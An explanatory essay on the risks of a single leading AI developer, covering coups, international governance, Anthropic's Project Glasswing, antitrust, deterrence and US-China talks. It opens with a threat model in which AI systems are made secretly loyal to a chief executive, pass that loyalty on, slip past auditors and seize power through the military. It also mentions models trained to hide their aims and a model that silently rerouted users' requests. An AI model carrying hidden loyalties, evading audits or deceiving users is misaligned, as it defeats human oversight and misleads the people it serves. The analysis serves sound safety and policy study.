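1. A developer with a large lead automates its research, and AI systems that obey the chief executive replace most of the human researchers.
2. The chief executive tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. Few people are left who might notice or object.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside auditors miss it because they have weaker AI and can't see all the training data and code.
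4. The armed forces buy the developer's systems because they are the best available, and gradually replace soldiers with them.
5. During a political crisis, the chief executive orders the systems to take over, and there are no longer enough human soldiers to stop them.

The last step matters because coups have usually needed many people to cooperate, and in established democracies soldiers have mostly refused. A plotter wouldn't need the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in the past when other units didn't intervene.

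A developer with no close competitor makes the third step much more likely to succeed. Suppose that each inspection has a 30 percent chance of catching the loyalty (an invented figure), and that six inspections take place before the armed forces use the system. If the inspections are independent, the loyalty gets past all of them with a probability of

0.7^6 ≈ 12 percent.

If all six rely on the leading developer's own AI and so have the same blind spots, the probability stays close to 70 percent. Auditors could use a competitor's AI instead, but only if one is nearly as good. In the worst case, the inspecting AI would have the secret loyalty too.

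This is still a long chain of events. Researchers have trained models that hide their aims until a chosen moment, but Forethought described such deception in 2025 as basic and easy to detect. The fourth step may be the least likely, because armed forces are cautious about handing weapons to machines, though a war could change that quickly. But a president might not need armed robots. With exclusive access to very capable AI, they could watch opponents, find legal loopholes and run better propaganda than anyone else, and then remove the checks on the office one at a time. Putting the leading project under government control would make this easier.

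Forethought acknowledges that having several developers doesn't remove the danger. Spreading the technology also has risks. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as strong hacking tools reach more people, a smaller group can disrupt a country at a critical moment. Forethought would therefore share dangerous abilities with several trusted organisations that watch each other, and make only safe abilities public.

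### Safeguards inside and outside the project

Many of Forethought's other safeguards are meant to stop any one person from changing a model or using it unobserved. Developers would train models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. Different teams would control different stages of training, several people would review all the code, and nobody could use a version without safeguards unless others approved. The developer would also compute a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training and store copies in several places, so that others could later check whether anyone had altered the weights. A fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that was already there when training ended, so auditors would also need the training data and code.

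Outside the developer, lawmakers from all major parties would learn what the most advanced models can do, including models that only the developer uses. The armed forces would buy from several suppliers whose systems came from different AI developers, and no single officer or politician could command enough of these systems to stage a coup. These military safeguards are the hardest to combine with a single leading developer, because they require other good suppliers.

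*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests how a single project could police itself. The project would have its own auditors as well as normal government oversight, a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe separately from the people managing that risk, and a division that plans for emergencies, including an attempt by insiders to seize power. These ideas are sensible, but the auditors and planners would work for the organisation whose leaders they might have to stop.

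A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that some of them, such as a contract between a developer and a government, can't be cancelled by one party alone. It also thinks that many people who might take power if it were easy would not first dismantle working controls. That is plausible, but it is a reason to set up the controls before anyone has a decisive lead.

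### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed that countries share control of a single project, modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium whose members voted in proportion to their investment. An earlier study, Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), argued that Intelsat was a better model than the Manhattan Project or the CERN physics laboratory because AGI's main uses would be commercial.

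In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill suggests nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries essential for making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would ban the training of frontier models outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to do the work. Training runs would be perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise, which would give the project enough of a lead to slow down when necessary. Other countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access and a share of the profits. Countries that refused would be cut out of trade in AI.

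The United States would own 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to cooperating countries, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could settle most questions by itself, and the other members could never outvote it. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States and all the other founders together would have 67 percent of the votes, just enough to pass such a decision.

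Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent and nobody voted those shares, the American share of the remaining votes would be

52 ÷ 77 = 68 percent.

The United States would then have two thirds of the votes on its own, and only the founders' rule would limit it on major decisions.

MacAskill proposes physical and technical safeguards as well as voting rules. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have a switch to shut all of them down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. These measures would protect the other members much better than a promise, because the US government could not seize a working system by occupying the data centres on its own soil. The switches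 would also let a single founder stop the project, perhaps during an emergency in which the others needed it.

MacAskill only tentatively favours the plan and worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. The United States also has little obvious reason to accept it. He suggests that partners could offer money, talent and a secure supply of chips, or threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, but admits that many such threats look unlikely today. They would become more credible if governments believed that AGI was close. But by then the United States might also be more confident that it could manage alone.

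### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a limited form of selective access in 2026. On 7 April, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that a model called Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public and instead gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million worth of free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

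Defenders did get a head start, and they found many flaws. An update of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. These are Anthropic's figures, but the company had security firms check part of its own search of open-source software. Of 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical, 91 percent were real and 62 percent were as serious as Mythos had estimated.

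Fixing the flaws took much longer. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source programmers, who had fixed 75, or 14 percent. It was still early in the 90 days that finders normally allow before publishing a flaw, but some programmers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Meanwhile, companies had used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were repairing their own code, which is easier, and those flaws may have been less serious. Even so, wide access to a weaker model may sometimes get more flaws fixed than narrow access to a stronger one.

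On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. The company expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes that Anthropic named neither the new partners nor their countries, so outsiders could not check whether it had chosen fairly.

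Organisations valued access enough to spend two months lobbying Anthropic for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and OpenAI was vetting users for its own restricted models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access could help them against competitors that Anthropic had left out. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose its partners for commercial reasons, but some of them were its investors or suppliers, and nobody outside the company and the government had a say in the choice.

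The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricted access concentrates power in a few companies and American agencies and draws money and attention away from making software more secure. In one example, when a request looked like distillation, Fable 5 at first passed it to a weaker model without telling the user. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the launch. The article also notes that the Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the budget of CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The proposed cut is a weakness in American policy, but restricting Mythos did not cause it, and a government could both restrict a model and fund software security. The article concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind.

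Anthropic later widened access. By August it was offering $35 million in credits to groups that help secure open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In October it opened a programme with three levels of access for qualifying security professionals. Power over who could use the best hacking tools was therefore concentrated for months, which is far from a lasting rise in anyone's share of power. The concentration could last longer if Anthropic again limited each new model to a small group of partners at first.

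Glasswing also shows that AI companies can restrict a dangerous model without a protected lead. Anthropic held Mythos back although OpenAI was close behind, and OpenAI restricted some of its own models too. But both companies were withholding one dangerous skill while still selling other models, and Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing members for Mythos once their free credits ran out. Pausing all work on more capable models would cost far more, and a company with a close competitor might not be willing to do it.

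### Favour and punishment

A government that can favour a developer can also punish it. Anthropic supplied its Claude models for classified government work but refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* In early 2026 the Pentagon asked it to drop these limits. When Anthropic refused, the government cancelled its contract, which OpenAI took over, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it*. The government also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to force it to remove the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies. Dario Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since one implied that the company was a danger and the other that its product was essential.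 Anthropic sued the government.

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic quickly because a competitor was willing to take the work. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, it would have been harder to drop, but the Pentagon would have had a much stronger reason to use emergency powers. Having several developers therefore protects the public against a government's misuse of AI only if enough of them refuse the same requests. With a single developer, that protection depends on whether the company can withstand pressure from the government that gave it its position.

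The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came after this dispute, and the Stimson Center warns that governments can also use safety reviews and export controls to discipline companies, as well as to protect the public. The Cairo Review predicts that US AI companies will stay in private hands but become more like defence contractors, with mandatory reporting, security clearances and government priority in a crisis. These arrangements would help officials monitor dangerous models, but would also give them many ways to pressure a company quietly. A developer with a protected lead would be especially vulnerable, because it could lose its exclusive contracts or its privileged supply of chips.

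### Can competitors agree to slow down?

Developers could also agree to slow down together, without giving anyone a protected lead. In the race model, such an agreement could let every team be more careful without giving up its chance of winning. But in the United States, competitors who agree to limit what they offer customers may break antitrust law.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions, and they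 want to represent all other paying subscribers. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The subscribers would have to prove an agreement existed. The four leaders made their statements in public, and supporting a proposal is not the same as promising to carry it out. If there was an agreement, safety might be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed buildings and bridges. The court held that Congress, not the competitors, must decide whether competition in an industry is too dangerous.

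The subscribers who brought the lawsuit do not object to a company slowing down on its own, but the race model predicts that a company with close competitors will avoid doing so. They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A legal requirement on every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, though it would take longer to arrange and would not bind companies abroad. Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to make them possible.

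There are good reasons not to give the companies a general antitrust exemption. Four competitors allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could easily end up discussing prices and release dates, and customers would find it hard to tell whether a delay was for safety or the result of collusion. The government could instead let the companies share test results and agree on specific precautions, with officials present and the decisions published. The companies would still compete on everything else, and no single developer would need to be far ahead.

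## How rival states might respond to a single leader

In the race model, a large lead makes the leader safer because its competitors can only speed up or lose. But rival states can also form alliances, steal the leader's technology, sabotage its data centres or negotiate, and they may have reason to do so even if the leader means them no harm.

### Why good intentions are not enough

A foreign government has to plan for how the leading state will behave in ten years, and officials in office today can promise little about that. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that weaker states worry about a dominant power's future conduct however moderately it behaves now. He also thought that a country without a serious rival becomes less predictable. In his view, the Soviet threat had kept American policy steady for decades, because protecting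 allies also protected the United States. Without that threat, American policy could become "capricious".

Even defensive work with AI can look threatening to rival states. Mythos found thousands of software flaws, and until people fix them, anyone who has the list could use it to break into other countries' computers. A Chinese official cannot check whether American spies have seen it. Restricting the model adds to the worry, because outsiders can't test it and have to guess what it does.

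### Power, threat and cost

Waltz expected other states to balance against a dominant power, by building up their own strength or by allying, until power was roughly even again. Coalitions had formed against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. He admitted that his theory could not predict when this would happen. In 2000 he named China, Japan, Russia and the European Union (or a coalition led by Germany) as candidates to restore the balance. China has since become a serious rival, but the other three have not.

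In *The origins of alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt studied how states in the Middle East chose their allies between 1955 and 1979, and concluded that they mostly joined together against threats rather than against power alone. How threatening a state is depends on its strength, but also on how close it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive it seems. This helps explain why so many countries sided with the United States in the Cold War, although it was the stronger superpower.

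A third view is that a large enough lead discourages opposition. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that a world with one superpower could be both durable and peaceful. According to Monteiro's *Unrest Assured*, Wohlforth expected no state to match the United States in any element of power for many decades. That was too confident, since China overtook the United States in manufacturing about ten years later. He and Stephen Brooks also disputed the common belief that the United States would provoke a coalition against itself by acting alone (*International Relations Theory and the Case against Unilateralism*, 2005). They thought other major powers would find balancing against it too expensive.

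A joint project is expensive partly because each partner would rather let the others pay. Suppose that a rival AI laboratory would cost €100 billion and be worth €30 billion to each of five governments (invented figures). If all five share the cost, each pays €20 billion and gains €10 billion. If one drops out but can still use the models, it gains €30 billion, while the other four gain €5 billion each. If a second drops out, the remaining three lose money and the project collapses. The members could prevent this by limiting hosted access to those who pay, but not if they published the weights, because then they could not shut anyone out.

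For AI, the three theories give different advice to a government that is ahead:

| Theory | Who would respond | What would speed up the response | What would slow it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waltz | Any state strong enough to compete, friendly or not | A wider lead | A lack of capable partners |
| Walt | States that feel threatened | Cut-offs, threats and AI built for attack | Reliable access and restraint |
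| Brooks and Wohlforth | Very few while the lead is large | A narrower lead or cheaper technology | A wider lead |

Events after the Cold War mostly supported Brooks and Wohlforth's argument. Even Christopher Layne, who expected American dominance to end, conceded in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* that no new great power had yet emerged to balance the United States militarily. But a lack of open opposition is weak evidence that other states accept the leader. A contributor to *World Out of Balance* (2011), essays on Brooks and Wohlforth's later work, suggested that China was avoiding provocation until it was ready.

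In AI, Walt's theory best explains the behaviour of American allies. They had relied on American models for years, and replacing them became much more urgent when the United States cut off access in June 2026. Walt (2026) had already written in January, in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, that the world's reaction to President Trump's threats should surprise nobody. Still, many of the allies' projects began before the June order, and their budgets are small compared with those of the leading American companies, as Brooks and Wohlforth would expect. China's behaviour fits both Waltz's and Walt's theories, because China faces a stronger country that has also restricted its supply of chips since 2022.

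### When a declining state acts first

A state that expects to fall behind might attack while it still has a good chance of winning. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is always a peaceful division that both would prefer. But Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), explains that the rising state may be unable to convince its rival that it will keep to such a division. Once it is stronger, it can demand more, and no court or police force will hold it to the old terms.

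Suppose that two states share benefits worth 1 a year. The rising state would win a war today with probability p, and next year that probability will increase by Δ. War destroys a share d of the benefits, and the winner keeps the rest for good. If the declining state fights now, it can expect

(1 − p)(1 − d)

a year. If it waits, the rising state will be able to get (p + Δ)(1 − d) by fighting and won't accept less, so the declining state will have at most

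1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d).

A declining state that cares mostly about the long run prefers to fight now if the first amount is larger than the second. After some rearranging, this happens when

Δ > d ÷ (1 − d).

For example, suppose the rising state's chance of winning, p, is 40 percent today and 80 percent next year, and war destroys a fifth of the benefits. The shift of 0.4 is larger than 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, so the declining state does better by fighting now. It gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year from fighting now and only 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 from waiting. An equal split would be better than war today for both sides, since the rising state could expect only 0.32 from fighting. But next year the rising state could get 0.64 by fighting, so it would no longer accept half. If its chance of winning rose only to 60 percent, the declining state would get 0.52 by waiting and would not attack.

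The rising state could try to compensate the declining state in advance by giving up everything until the shift arrives. In the example, this works only if the period before the shift accounts for at least 19 percent of the value the declining state places on its whole future. When power shifts within months, that period is too short to provide enough compensation. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) shows mathematically that a slow but persistent shift can also cause a war, sometimes after a delay.

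For the United States and China, the most important number may be d, the share of what they are competing for that a war would destroy. If d is more than one half, d ÷ (1 − d) is more than 1, and no probability can increase by that much. A nuclear war would easily destroy more than half, so in this model neither country would start one to stop the other's AI programme. Each would have a reason to look for a less destructive way to do so.

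### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give one country control over the rest. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was head of the AI data company Scale AI at the time.

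They argue that a rival has reason to stop such a project whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, the leader might dominate everyone else. If the leader loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. The rival could respond in stages:

1. Spy on the developer's staff, devices and messages.
2. Secretly spoil the training data or weights, or make chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack a data centre's computers, cooling or power supply.
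4. Bomb the data centre or its power plant.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The early stages are far less damaging than war. If the losses from sabotage and the retaliation for it came to only 2 percent of what was at stake, Powell's formula would give a threshold of about 2 percentage points, which even a modest AI advance might exceed. This estimate is rough because war in Powell's model settles the dispute for good, but a sabotaged company can rebuild. The rival would therefore have to keep sabotaging it.

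Hendrycks and colleagues think a determined state could not protect its project well enough. Putting a huge data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. The site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They therefore oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, has recommended. Satellites would easily find such a site, and China would respond before it was finished. This is a serious problem for any plan to give one developer a protected lead. The lead is meant to allow more caution, but it could provoke an attack before the developer could use it.

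Deterrence could also make AI development safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophical paper generally sceptical of a race, notes that mutual deterrence slows down both sides' development, which a race would speed up.

AI projects are much harder to see than missile silos. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A better algorithm could also produce a large advance without any new construction. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, reports that the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro found this kind of uncertainty to be necessary for preventive war over military investments. If rivals could see such an investment in full, their threats would deter it. If they can't, a state may invest in secret, and its rivals may attack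 a state that isn't investing, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that no longer existed.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that watching rival projects is an open-ended problem with no purely technical solution. They suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. An AI system might do the inspecting, an idea they call speculative, and report only whether a site was building a forbidden model, without revealing any of its code. The Chinese government would probably resist this, since some Chinese experts see any inspection of a model's inner workings as a cover for espionage, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (2026).

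States have not agreed on what would justify an attack on an AI developer. AI models improve in many small steps, without an event as unmistakable as a nuclear test. A state that attacked early might destroy an ordinary business. If it waited for proof, the developer might already have copied the finished weights to other sites. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, and that they distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services, but they list defining the thresholds as an open problem.

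Sabotage could easily escalate. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers became good at keeping out hackers and spies, rivals would be left with only the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They want states to improve their cyberattacks, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

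A cyberattack that goes unnoticed can delay a rival's AI project but can't deter it. This conflicts with one argument for cyberattacks, which is that the victim may mistake the damage for an ordinary training failure. A more obvious attack is a better warning, but it also gives the victim more reason to retaliate.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. But no state is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's attempt to build the most advanced AI, so their claim is still a prediction. The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants. Covert sabotage did not remove the pressure to use force, even against a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

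### Stealing what the leader withholds

Theft is easier than sabotage and gives the thief something to use. On 30 April 2026, three weeks after Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos to the public, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University testified to the commission that had recommended a Manhattan Project for AI. He argued that China's reasons to steal American AI had been limited until recently but were growing (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). One new reason was that nobody in China could try Mythos, so if the Chinese wanted to know what it could do, "they have to steal it". AI companies also held records of thousands of unfixed flaws, which made them more attractive targets.

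The argument is convincing about motive, but withholding a model also removes the easiest way to copy it. A company that could have distilled Mythos through ordinary accounts would instead need spies or hackers to break into Anthropic. Fewer organisations can do that, but those that succeed get the model itself rather than an imitation. Withholding may therefore lead to fewer but more damaging thefts.

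Nobody has publicly reported a theft of Mythos's weights. China Books Review's *Before parity* (2026) says that Chinese intelligence is without doubt making every effort against the model. This is plausible, but the article gives no evidence for it. Chinese spying on American technology goes back more than twenty years and has targeted companies whose products anyone could buy, so some of it would be happening anyway.

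Lohn also points out that China's government does not simply want American AI. It blocks American models, and in late April it had not bought any of the advanced chips the United States had recently allowed it to buy. Chinese companies are mainly trying to spread cheap models that are good enough for most work. A government with these priorities might want to study a stolen Mythos, or use it for espionage, without letting its industry depend on it.

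*Before parity* also proposes a way to weaken the motive for theft. Anthropic's engineers would use Mythos to check the software of selected Chinese companies, within a strict usage limit, and China would show restraint in return. This would give China some of the defensive benefits while Anthropic kept the weights. A Chinese agency that wanted the model for attacks would still have a reason to steal it. Lohn prefers to make theft harder by setting specific security standards for large developers and giving public support only to those that can protect their technology.

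The same article predicts that China will have more reason for sabotage the further behind it feels. But Powell's model suggests that the danger is greatest when a state expects the gap to widen quickly and permanently. A state that is far behind but expects the gap to stay the same gains little by acting now.

### Rival institutions and middle-power coalitions

Excluded states can also try to change who writes the rules. China has emphasised the United Nations and the participation of developing countries, and Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese analysts fear a bilateral arrangement with the United States would weaken China's claim to speak for those countries. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. Anthropic announced Mythos nine months later, so its decision to withhold the model can't have caused the proposal, though American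 chip controls may have contributed. Such an organisation could win China customers and diplomatic support, but wouldn't by itself give any member a better model.

Middle powers, meaning rich or influential countries that cannot match the two leaders on their own, could work together in several ways. The most expensive is to build their own frontier models, which is the aim of the planned European Future AI Lab. They could instead bargain as a group. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, for example, could ask for guaranteed access to American models in return for their chipmaking equipment and parts. This would cost far less than a laboratory, but withholding those exports would hurt their own companies, and all four countries depend on American military protection. The cheapest option is to share computers and copies of open-weight models, so that losing a hosted service does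 less damage.

Joint research and shared computing have begun on a small scale, but using chip equipment as a common bargaining tool is still only an idea. A broad coalition with China against the United States looks unlikely, because Japan and South Korea have more to fear from a powerful neighbour than from a distant ally that sometimes cuts them off. Hedging between China and the United States is more plausible. MacCarthy expects the United States to have trouble persuading other countries to give up Chinese models, now that they know American ones can suddenly become unavailable (*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, 2026).

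### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The most visible response to Mythos has been negotiation. American and Chinese officials had held only one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and it went badly, with the Americans wanting to discuss misuse and the Chinese wanting to discuss American restrictions. According to Geopolitechs, Mythos was an important reason AI returned to the agenda in spring 2026, since a model that could automate parts of a cyberattack alarmed even Washington. China's progress probably mattered as well, because if China was going to have a similar model within a year, the United States could not keep such tools away from criminals by itself.

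The US and Chinese governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to begin talks on AI (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). They held the first talks in September, during trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

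After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control but does not mention a military agreement. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls on China again.

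Both governments can therefore negotiate about accidents while competing as hard as before. Former American officials told Chow that talks are still useful because they give Washington some insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Chinese officials presumably learn something about the United States too.

A deal that limited the competition itself would run into the problem Powell describes. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese observers believe the United States seeks rules when its lead is small and relies on pressure when it is large. They also doubt that a president's promise would survive Congress or the next election. Americans have similar doubts about China, given its record of cyberattacks. MacCarthy's proposal avoids some of this distrust because independent auditors would test every model, wherever it came from, for the same few dangers before release.

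*Before parity* suggests a more direct remedy. When a model crossed an agreed threshold, its developer would hold it back for a time so that others could repair their defences, and China would promise to do the same if it took the lead. In Powell's terms, this would slow the shift in power and leave more time to bargain. But each side would need to know when the other had crossed the threshold, even with a model used only in secret. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods could help the two governments agree on what to measure. By early December 2026, neither had publicly accepted any limit on how capable its models may become.
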